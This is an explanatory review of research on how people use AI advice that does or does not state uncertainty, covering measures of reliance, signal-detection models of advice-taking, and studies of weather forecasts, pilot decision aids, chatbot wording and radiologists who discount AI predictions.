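# How people act on hedged and decisive AI advice

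## How advice-taking is studied and what counts as a better decision

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions look at how people use a computer's advice when they make the final choice themselves. Some of this research examines how the advice expresses doubt. A hedge is a signal, given with the advice, that it may be wrong. It can be words ("I'm not sure, but"), a number such as a percentage, or a graphic. Decisive advice has no such signal, or comes with an explicit claim of certainty. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce both kinds of advice, and developers can influence how often they produce each.

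Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared decisive and hedged versions of the same AI answers. They put hard yes-or-no medical questions to Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model. The decisive replies opened with "Yes" or "No". For the hedged version, the researchers replaced that word with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" and left the rest unchanged, including the links to sources. Two people with the same question could therefore read the same information with or without a warning.

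The person who gets the warning may decide better by checking the answer and keeping it only if it holds up. They may also set the answer aside and use their own judgement, or turn to another source that sounds more certain. Research supports each of these expectations, but to weigh it, readers need to know how the experiments are run and what the researchers measure.

### The judge-advisor experiment

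Most of the evidence comes from variants of the judge-advisor experiment, which goes back to work by the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley in 1989. One participant, the judge, makes the decision. The advisor, who may be a person or an algorithm, only gives an opinion.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) describes a typical advice-taking experiment. Two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and participants had to say which box held more. They answered by clicking on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", with a gap in the middle so that they had to choose a side. A photograph of a virtual adviser then appeared, and a recorded voice gave either a hesitant opinion, such as "I think it was on the left", or a confident one, such as "I'm sure it was on the left!" Participants then clicked again to give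 a final answer, with their first answer still visible. Half of them heard a tone if their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

Experiments with AI advisers use these same steps with different tasks. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with a short explanation, after which they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

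In the answer-first form, people give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, so researchers can see what they thought beforehand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people rely on AI, and 20 of them used this form. One drawback is that someone who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. The form also differs from ordinary use, since few people write down their own answer before they open a chatbot.

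In the advice-first form, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. Kim and colleagues chose this form because they did not expect lay participants to be able to answer the medical questions unaided, so a first answer would have been close to a guess. This form doesn't record what participants would have answered without advice, so Kim and colleagues recruited a separate group of 114 people who answered the same questions with no mention of AI. This group's answers matched the AI's 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% among people who saw the AI's decisive replies. Well over half of the agreement among people who saw those replies would probably have occurred without advice, and only the gap of about 22 points reflects the AI's influence.

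Both forms are very different from ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies of advice, most of them laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the adviser is an anonymous stranger, the judge cannot choose whether to receive advice, the decision takes minutes, and the stakes are little more than a small payment. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on hedging, because most experiments of this kind give participants one piece of advice and no other source, and so cannot show whether people would turn to a surer one. Kim and colleagues did allow this by telling participants to use any resources they liked.

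### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Switching is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. It can be measured only in studies that ask for an answer before showing the advice.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

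Suppose a person guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an AI gives 600 km, and the person settles on 460 km. They have moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Staying at 400 km would give a weight of 0, and adopting the AI's figure would give 1. Researchers often treat 0.5, the midpoint, as the sensible benchmark because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when experimenters described the adviser in neutral terms, 32% when the description suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

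People who use advice differently can have the same average weight on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who always moves three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. The method of averaging also matters, because two papers could report different weights for identical behaviour. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation from a company's AI. The weight was 0.38 when the researchers averaged within each participant and then across participants. It was 0.65 when they fitted one weight to the pooled data, which gives more influence to rounds where the person and the AI started far apart.

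Final accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the measure closest to what people want from advice. Sixteen of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported it.

Many experiments also record confidence. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, their confidence in the AI's answer and in their own final answer. These ratings can move separately, since a person may have less confidence in a hedged reply, check it, and end up surer of their own conclusion. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that judges' confidence in their first answer and their trust in the advice together predict how much of it they take. Pescetelli and Yeung's sliding scale combines choice and confidence, so it records the adviser's influence when a participant moves from "60% sure left" to "90% sure left", which a count of switches would not record.

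### Reliance, and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance means acting on advice, while trust is an attitude towards the adviser. One can easily occur without the other. A driver may distrust a navigation app but follow it anyway because the roads are unfamiliar. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance from behaviour. Pescetelli and Yeung measured both by periodically asking participants to rate each adviser's reliability and tracking how far each adviser moved participants' answers.

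Behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies in hundreds of thousands of real chatbot exchanges by whether they accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it. The transcripts do not show what the users believed or later did.

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, a narrower idea, is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice when one would have decided correctly without it.

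An answer-first study can observe reliance directly when the person and the AI initially disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes for a two-way question. If the person was right and the AI is wrong, the person either keeps the correct answer or abandons it, which is automation bias. If the person was wrong and the AI is right, they either accept the correction or keep the wrong answer. When the first answer already matches the advice, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

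Researchers disagree on which cases to count when measuring overreliance on AI, and the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 100 questions. Before seeing the advice, a person has the same wrong answer as the AI on 40 of them and the right answer on the other 60. The person then keeps the 40 wrong answers and switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the 60. About half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed would count every final answer that matches the wrong advice, which gives a rate of 52% but includes the 40 answers that were wrong before the person saw the advice. The others would consider only the 60 questions on which the person first disagreed with the AI, and count the 12 answers that changed from right to wrong after the advice, which gives 20%.

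### Calibration and discrimination

A hedge is useful only if it is related to error, and this relation can take two forms, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, if an AI is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

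In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast is the same on wet and dry days, so nobody can use it to decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry day, is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so anyone who notices the pattern will know when to carry one. An AI that is right on 77% of questions and attaches "77% sure" to every answer has the same problem as the first forecaster.

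Studies do not always distinguish calibration from discrimination. Pescetelli and Yeung define calibration as how expressed confidence scales with the probability of being correct, and their calibrated advisers were right more often when they said "I'm sure". This is closer to discrimination as defined here. Hedging guarantees neither calibration nor discrimination, because a model can output "I'm not sure" as a matter of style.

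People also differ in discrimination, the ability to tell when to give way to an adviser who disagrees with them.

### Advice-taking as signal detection

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out real signals from noise, makes this last idea exact. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to explain why people who receive AI advice do worse than a simple rule for combining independent human and AI judgements. Their account needs four quantities. The person's accuracy without help is pH, and the AI's accuracy is pAI. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person takes right advice when it contradicts their own answer. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they take wrong advice when it contradicts their own answer. For a question with two possible answers,

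team accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The middle term covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person keeps their answer. The last term covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches to the AI's answer. When both are wrong the team is wrong, so that case adds nothing. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent. The second assumption is a simplification, since in their own data people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

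In an answer-first study, researchers can calculate HR and FAR directly from the cases where participants disagreed with the AI. Berger and colleagues estimated these rates for studies where one group saw advice and another did not. For each question, they took the share of the unadvised group who disagreed with the AI and calculated how much of that disagreement the advice removed.

A little algebra puts the formula in a handier form:

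team accuracy = pH + (1 − pH)pAI·HR − pH(1 − pAI)·FAR

The person starts from their own accuracy, gains from right advice taken and loses from wrong advice taken.

Across ten datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest predictions and other tasks, Berger and colleagues found that the AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they took its right advice in 34% of cases and rejected its wrong advice in 80%, so HR is 0.34 and FAR is 0.20. Suppose for the example that the person alone is right 70% of the time. Then

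team accuracy = 0.70 + (0.231 × 0.34) − (0.161 × 0.20) = 0.746

The team is right 74.6% of the time, better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone.

Two further numbers, discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), describe the person's behaviour. Discrimination is z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. If people take right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is zero. Response bias is −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]. A positive c means the person tends to turn advice down, whatever its quality. With the rates above, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63, so these people only weakly distinguish right advice from wrong and lean towards their own answers. The table starts from these values and changes one number at a time.

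| Behaviour | HR | FAR | d′ | c | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 34.0% | 20.0% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 74.6% |
| Takes less advice | 19.7% | 10.0% | 0.43 | 1.07 | 72.9% |
| Takes more advice | 58.5% | 41.5% | 0.43 | 0 | 76.8% |
| Chooses better among advice | 44.9% | 13.0% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 78.3% |

Suppose a hedge makes people warier of all the AI's advice, so that they follow wrong advice 10% of the time instead of 20%. The hedge would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance. But people would also reject more right advice, and because the AI is right more often than they are, their decisions would get worse overall. If they instead got better at telling right advice from wrong, they could become more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone.

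Whether taking less advice helps depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI in the example were right only half the time, the same drop in advice-taking would raise team accuracy from 68.1% to 69.5%, even though people would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often set the AI's error rate themselves. Kim and colleagues used eight questions, and the AI was right on four. When the AI is wrong that often, accuracy may rise only because people took less of its advice.

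A hedge can also improve people's choices without their learning any new skill. If a model hedges mainly on wrong answers, a person who discounts all hedged answers will cut FAR by more than HR. If the model hedges at random, discounting hedged answers only makes the person more reluctant to follow advice overall.

### Why agreement and trust scores are not enough

The rate at which people agree with an AI does not by itself show whether they are making better decisions. Suppose an AI answers 100 two-choice questions, 77 of them correctly, and people agree with ten fewer of its answers after designers add hedges. People make ten more correct decisions if all ten answers were wrong and ten fewer if all ten were right, but the agreement rate is the same in both cases. Counts of how often people switch answers and measures of how much weight they give advice have the same problem, unless researchers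 report them separately for right and wrong advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice, with the AI right on 75% of trials. Under one presentation, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. Under another, the rates were 77.4% and 35.4%. Someone worried about overreliance would prefer the first presentation and someone worried about underreliance the second, but people were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong under both. Weighting these rates by how often the AI was right gives about 62% correct decisions under the first presentation and 67% under the second, so the one with more overreliance produced better results.

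Trust scores are an even less direct measure of decisions. Participants usually rate the system as a whole, once, at the end, so the scores can't be used to tell which of the AI's answers they accepted. Lower trust is also hard to interpret, because it is an improvement if people had overestimated the AI and a loss if they had underestimated it. Even if hedging led people to reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones, the average rating might not change.

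## The case that stated uncertainty improves decisions

An AI's advice is usually better in some cases than in others. People who know how likely each piece of advice is to be wrong can follow the stronger advice and think through or check the weaker advice, rather than having to treat all of it alike. This is the main reason many researchers expect hedges to improve decisions.

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) is an early statement of this view. Its running example is a system that estimates whether a patient has breast cancer. Doctors who treat all its predictions the same may follow wrong ones and ignore correct ones, so they would do better to check the system's uncertainty before using a prediction in a diagnosis.

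Bhatt and colleagues argue that stated uncertainty helps only if the estimates are calibrated and people can understand them. Suppose designers want a medical AI system to pass a case to a doctor whenever its chance of error is above 5%. If the system overstates its uncertainty, doctors will spend time on many cases that it had right. If it understates its uncertainty, patients may get the wrong treatment because no doctor reviewed a doubtful prediction. Even a calibrated estimate can mislead if it is presented in the wrong form. If the system gave a 95% range for the stage of a cancer, the range for many healthy patients might include early-stage disease, and doctors might start to override the system every time.

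Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, distinguish a system's overall accuracy, which doesn't help the user with the case at hand, from a confidence score, which shows how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. They also cite evidence that a warning can reduce overreliance by making people think analytically about uncertain cases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that chatbots need to signal their confidence in words for people to get the full benefit of working with them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) states, "Appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated AI confidence."

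### When it pays to set hedged advice aside

A worked example shows how much a person could gain. Suppose an AI hedges on 30% of cases. It is right on 90% of the cases where it doesn't hedge and on 55% of those where it does. Someone who always follows it will be right this often:

(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.55) = 79.5%

Now suppose the person follows the unhedged advice but uses their own judgement on the hedged cases, and is right on 65% of them:

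(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.65) = 82.5%

If they are right on only 50% of the hedged cases, the total falls to 78%, and they would have done better to ignore the hedges. The general rule is

change in accuracy = share of cases hedged × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

A person gains from setting hedged advice aside only if they are more accurate than the AI on the hedged cases. Someone who is right 65% of the time on every kind of question is much less accurate than this AI overall, but can still improve on its results by taking over the cases where it is right less than 65% of the time.

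The gain in the example is modest. The person has to think through 30 of every 100 cases to get three more right, so the effort is justified only if avoiding one mistake is worth more than thinking through about ten cases. The gain is much larger if the person can look the answer up. It also depends on whether the AI hedges on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. The last column of the table is for an AI with the same overall accuracy that hedges on a random 30% of cases, so it is right 79.5% of the time whether or not it hedges.

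| What the person does on hedged cases | Total accuracy, informative hedges | Total accuracy, random hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI anyway | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Uses own judgement, right 50% of the time | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Uses own judgement, right 65% of the time | 82.5% | 75.2% |
| Looks the answer up, right 95% of the time | 91.5% | 84.2% |

Hedge precision, the share of hedged answers that are wrong, is 45% with informative hedges and 20.5% with random ones. With random hedges, a person who relies on their own judgement instead of the hedged answer would have to be right more than 79.5% of the time to gain anything.

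This calculation uses the person's accuracy on the hedged cases, which may be well below their usual accuracy. Questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, as in Berger and colleagues' data, so someone who is right on 70% of all questions may be right on only half of those where the AI hedges. But the rule assumes the person discards every hedged answer. Someone who discards a hedged answer only when they have a good reason to think it wrong can gain even if their average accuracy on the hedged cases is below the AI's.

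The source of a system's uncertainty affects whether a person is likely to do better than the system. Bhatt and colleagues separate uncertainty that comes from noise in the data, such as an unreliable medical test, from uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a system may have been trained on few young patients and be uncertain about them. A doctor who has treated many young patients could then have relevant knowledge that the system lacks. If the system is uncertain because the test is unreliable, a doctor who reads the same result has no such advantage and would need to order a better test.

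### Weather forecasts with probabilities

A stated probability can also help people who know nothing that the adviser doesn't, when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. A forecast that roads will probably stay free of ice may well be right, but a town might still want to salt them if the chance of ice is one in five.

The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc studied this decision with University of Washington students in work published in 2012. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in detail. Participants played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter days, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and not salting led to a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Participants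 who managed the budget well could win a small amount of real money.

If the chance of freezing is p, leaving the roads untreated costs $6,000 × p on average. That is more than the $1,000 price of salt whenever p is above one sixth, or about 17%. On a day with a forecast low of 35°F and a 20% chance of freezing, not salting costs $1,200 on average, so the manager should salt, even though the roads will stay above freezing on four out of five such days.

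In the first experiment, LeClerc compared four forms of forecast, with 284 participants left after exclusions:

- the temperature alone
- the temperature and the chance of freezing as a percentage
- the temperature and the same chance as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this"
- the temperature and a recommendation from a computerised decision aid on whether to salt

The probabilities came from real forecasts, and LeClerc generated the observed temperatures to match them. For example, it froze on about 11% of the days when the stated chance was between 10% and 16%. The decision aid applied the 17% rule, so its recommendation was always the best one in the long run.

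LeClerc scored each decision by its average long-run cost, so that luck on a particular night did not count, and compared this with the cost of the best policy. People who saw only the temperature lost an average of $330 per decision relative to that policy. Those who saw a percentage lost $223 and those who saw a frequency lost $205, both significantly less. People who had the decision aid lost $293, not significantly different from the temperature-only group.

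The participants with probabilities were better at telling when salt was worth its price. They salted on 16% of the days when the chance of freezing was below 17%, compared with 26% for those without probabilities. When the chance was above 17%, they salted on 77% of days, compared with 70%. But when it was between 17% and 23%, they salted less often than people without probabilities, even though salting was worthwhile, apparently because such numbers looked too low to act on. Among those in the percentage group who described a cut-off, the average was about 31%, nearly twice the best cut-off of 17%.

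Participants also trusted forecasts more when they came with probabilities. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.14 for the temperature alone, 2.58 with percentages and 2.82 with frequencies. LeClerc suggests that a forecast with a stated chance of error seems less wrong when the temperature turns out differently. If so, admitting uncertainty could protect an adviser's reputation over a long series of decisions, even if it makes a single piece of advice sound weaker.

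The weakest point in this evidence is that the benefit depended on the order of the forecasts. Each participant saw one block of fairly accurate forecasts and one block with errors twice as large. The results above for average losses, errors and trust come from the participants who saw the accurate block first. Among those who saw the less accurate block first, the four groups made decisions of about the same quality. LeClerc's explanation is that participants did not regain trust once they had lost it. If this is right, people may ignore useful information about uncertainty from a source they have stopped trusting.

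The decision aid is the closest thing in these experiments to decisive AI advice. Always following it would have led to the best decision every day, but participants followed it for an average of only three days before giving it up. In the more accurate block, the aid recommended salt on 42 of 60 days, and only 17 of those 42 days had a freeze, so most of its recommendations looked like a waste of money. In a second experiment, explaining how the aid worked, or why its advice would pay in the long run, did not improve the overall quality of decisions.

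In a third experiment with 170 participants after exclusions, LeClerc gave some people the aid's recommendation together with the probability. Their decisions had an average long-run cost of $1,034 when the probability was a percentage and $1,054 when it was a frequency, compared with $1,121 for people who saw only the temperature. No group saw the recommendation alone or the probability alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, a computer can give a clear recommendation and state the uncertainty too, and people decide better with both than with the temperature forecast alone.

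### Pilots and a decision aid for icing

In the salting task, people could take as long as they liked and had only two actions to choose from. Ice on an aircraft is a harder problem because the pilot must diagnose it quickly while flying. Recovering from a tail stall can require nearly the opposite control inputs from recovering from a wing stall, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

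Sarter and colleagues had already found that accurate information from an automated aid improved how pilots handled icing, but that with inaccurate information they did worse than with no aid. Inaccurate information did the most harm when the aid told pilots what to do rather than describing the state of the aircraft, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would cope better with icing if they knew when to doubt a decision aid. The aid, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), helped them detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence, which, according to a presentation from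 NDIA, a US defence industry association, showed both the current level and how it had changed over time.

Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy better. The study had only 15 pilots in each group, but they were experts, and the main outcome was whether the aircraft stalled.

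The reversals suggest that the display helped pilots reconsider the aid's diagnosis when a recovery went poorly. A pilot who believes the aid is right may think the recovery needs more time, but one who sees that the aid's confidence is low has reason to suspect the diagnosis and try something else. The pilots did not have to diagnose the ice better than the aid at the start, because they could watch how the aircraft responded and correct themselves.

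Other experiments on automation have found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with the help of an automated adviser. Information about the adviser's confidence did not make their decisions more accurate or faster, or reduce their workload, possibly because they had no other task to do. Several experiments that did find a benefit gave people a second task, which left them less time to check the advice and more reason to depend on its stated confidence. People who have time to check every recommendation, unlike a pilot on an icy approach, may gain little from knowing which ones most need checking.

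### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

Forecasters and aircraft systems can display their uncertainty as a number, but a chatbot's users usually have only its prose, which may sound equally sure whether the answer is strong or weak.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information this leaves out. The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers could read off the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". They called these probabilities the model's confidence. The 301 participants in the main experiments never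 saw this confidence score. They read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare how well the models' confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence was thus a fairly good signal of error, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

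People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their estimates of its accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

A second set of experiments varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or without any reasoning. People's confidence followed the wording closely with all three models. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

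The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. They went back through the responses and kept only those where the wording a participant had seen happened to match. In those responses, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM2.

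This is good evidence that a few words can convey a model's internal confidence to its users, but the conditions were favourable. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that low, medium and high confidence were all well represented, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. In everyday use, a model may be confident about most of its answers, which would leave fewer doubtful ones for the wording to mark. Participants also saw the different wordings mixed together regardless of the model's confidence, so they had no chance to learn over many questions that "I am not sure" was a reliable warning.

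Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy either. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people could recognise when the model was likely to be wrong but did not know enough to improve on its answers. The participants therefore did not meet the condition from the worked example.

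### Users with knowledge of their own

Clinicians are more likely to have a useful opinion when an AI is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making* (Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students received diagnostic recommendations from an AI. One group got no information about the AI's uncertainty, another got a moderate amount, and the third got a lot.

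Both amounts of information gave participants a more accurate understanding of the system and reduced the mental effort of using it. These two changes accounted for more appropriate reliance: participants were better at following the AI when they should and rejecting it otherwise. How transparent the system seemed did not account for this improvement, and the larger amount of information did not make the system seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount works best.

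The experiment supports the view that stated uncertainty helps people who have expertise, but the explanation for this is less certain. The researchers randomly assigned the amount of information but could not randomly assign participants' understanding or mental effort, so some other difference between people could explain why these were associated with better reliance. The preference for a moderate amount of information over a large amount is also tentative, because each group had about 34 people.

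Even experts can miss an AI's errors when its uncertainty scores don't flag them. In a small study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at images of blood cells with an AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where its prediction was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that uncertainty scores alone cannot prevent overreliance. But they had deliberately chosen equal numbers of wrong predictions with high and low uncertainty scores, and the low scores would have encouraged experts to accept the mistakes. The study also had no group that saw the predictions without scores, so the experts might have agreed with even more of the wrong predictions without them.

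In the studies of salting, icing and diagnosis, where people made better decisions, information about uncertainty helped them see when the advice was likely to fail, and they could do something useful about it. The road managers could pay for salt and the pilots could undo a response that was not working, so neither needed to predict better than the system. The clinicians could draw on their training. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also received an informative signal, at least when the wording matched the model's confidence, but their only alternative was their own answer, which was less likely to be right than the model's.

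## The case that people fall back on their own judgement

A person who knows more than the AI about a doubtful case should set its advice aside. But people often prefer their own opinion even when they know no more than the adviser. If they already give advice too little weight, a hedge may give them another reason to ignore it, including when the AI is right.

### Egocentric discounting

Psychologists call this preference for one's own opinion egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but gave both less weight than their own estimates. *Seeking advice* describes egocentric discounting as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

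Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much people favour their own estimates over advice. Thirty undergraduates estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each question, they then saw their own estimate beside another student's, drawn at random from 50 earlier answers, and gave a final estimate. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. The average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than half the weight. Yet the advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 49.6 years compared with 56.1.

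Suppose that two people's errors are independent and that neither tends to guess too early or too late. The best weight is then

weight on advice = own error variance ÷ (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

where the variance is the average squared error. For two equally accurate people, this gives the usual benchmark of 0.5. A weight of 0.27 would be right only if the adviser's typical error were about 1.6 times as large as the person's own. The students therefore treated ordinary advice much as they should have treated advice from a clearly worse source. If a hedge had made them discount it further, they would have moved even further from the best weight, unless the hedged advice really was that bad.

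In this task, however, the students got most of the benefit of a second opinion despite discounting it. Even at the low weight they gave it, the advice reduced their average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv used the true dates to work out that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. If everyone had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, Yaniv calculated, errors would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

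Giving good advice too little weight can do more harm when the answer is yes or no. Someone who moves a quarter of the way towards a better estimate of a date gets part of the benefit, but a doctor who becomes only slightly less sure that a mole is harmless will still send the patient home.

People whose own estimates are more accurate also discount advice most when it is furthest from what they think. In a second study with 48 participants, Yaniv chose advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from each person's first estimate. Among the more accurate half of participants, the weight they gave the advice fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. The less accurate half showed no decline, with weights of 0.44 and 0.49. The discounting is partly sensible, because people whose guesses are usually close to the truth have reason to doubt a very different one. But it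 also means that they take little from the advice that could correct their largest mistakes.

### Why people favour their own opinions

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Knowledgeable people can recall more evidence for their own view, so they discount advice more, as they did in these studies. If this is right, a hedge should make the imbalance worse, because it weakens the case for the advice but not the person's own reasons.

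Another possible explanation is that people overrate themselves. Yaniv doubts this because participants gave more weight to better advice and took more of it when they knew less. But people could do both and still consistently overrate themselves. A third explanation is that people dislike abandoning a position they have taken. However, Yaniv's participants answered privately at a computer, did not have to justify their estimates and earned money for accuracy, so they had little reason to defend a first guess.

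*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* interprets this behaviour more favourably. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world where trusting others too much can be very harmful. On this view, discounting advice is a sensible default that works badly in experiments where the advisers are honest and competent. It may work badly with an accurate AI for the same reason.

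People may favour their own judgement even when an adviser has a good record. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. An AI that is usually right could therefore lose much of its influence after a few visible mistakes.

### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Much of the early research on discounting used students and trivia questions, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) studied 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each condition, they gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined verdict of five experienced chest radiologists.

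Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. It gave a probability for each condition, so a prediction near 0% or 100% was close to decisive advice and one near 50% was in effect a hedge. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember the earlier prediction.

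The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a probability close to zero, a confident prediction that the patient did not have the condition. They did worse than with no AI when its probability was near the middle of the range. Too few cases had predictions above 80% to say much about confident predictions that a condition was present.

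To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines the two sources of evidence correctly. Their model has the form

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight radiologists gave to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they gave to their own odds that the patient had the condition, formed before seeing the AI's prediction. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times likelier its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner would leave out of the AI's evidence anything they had already taken into account, and would then give both a weight of 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists showed egocentric discounting, giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

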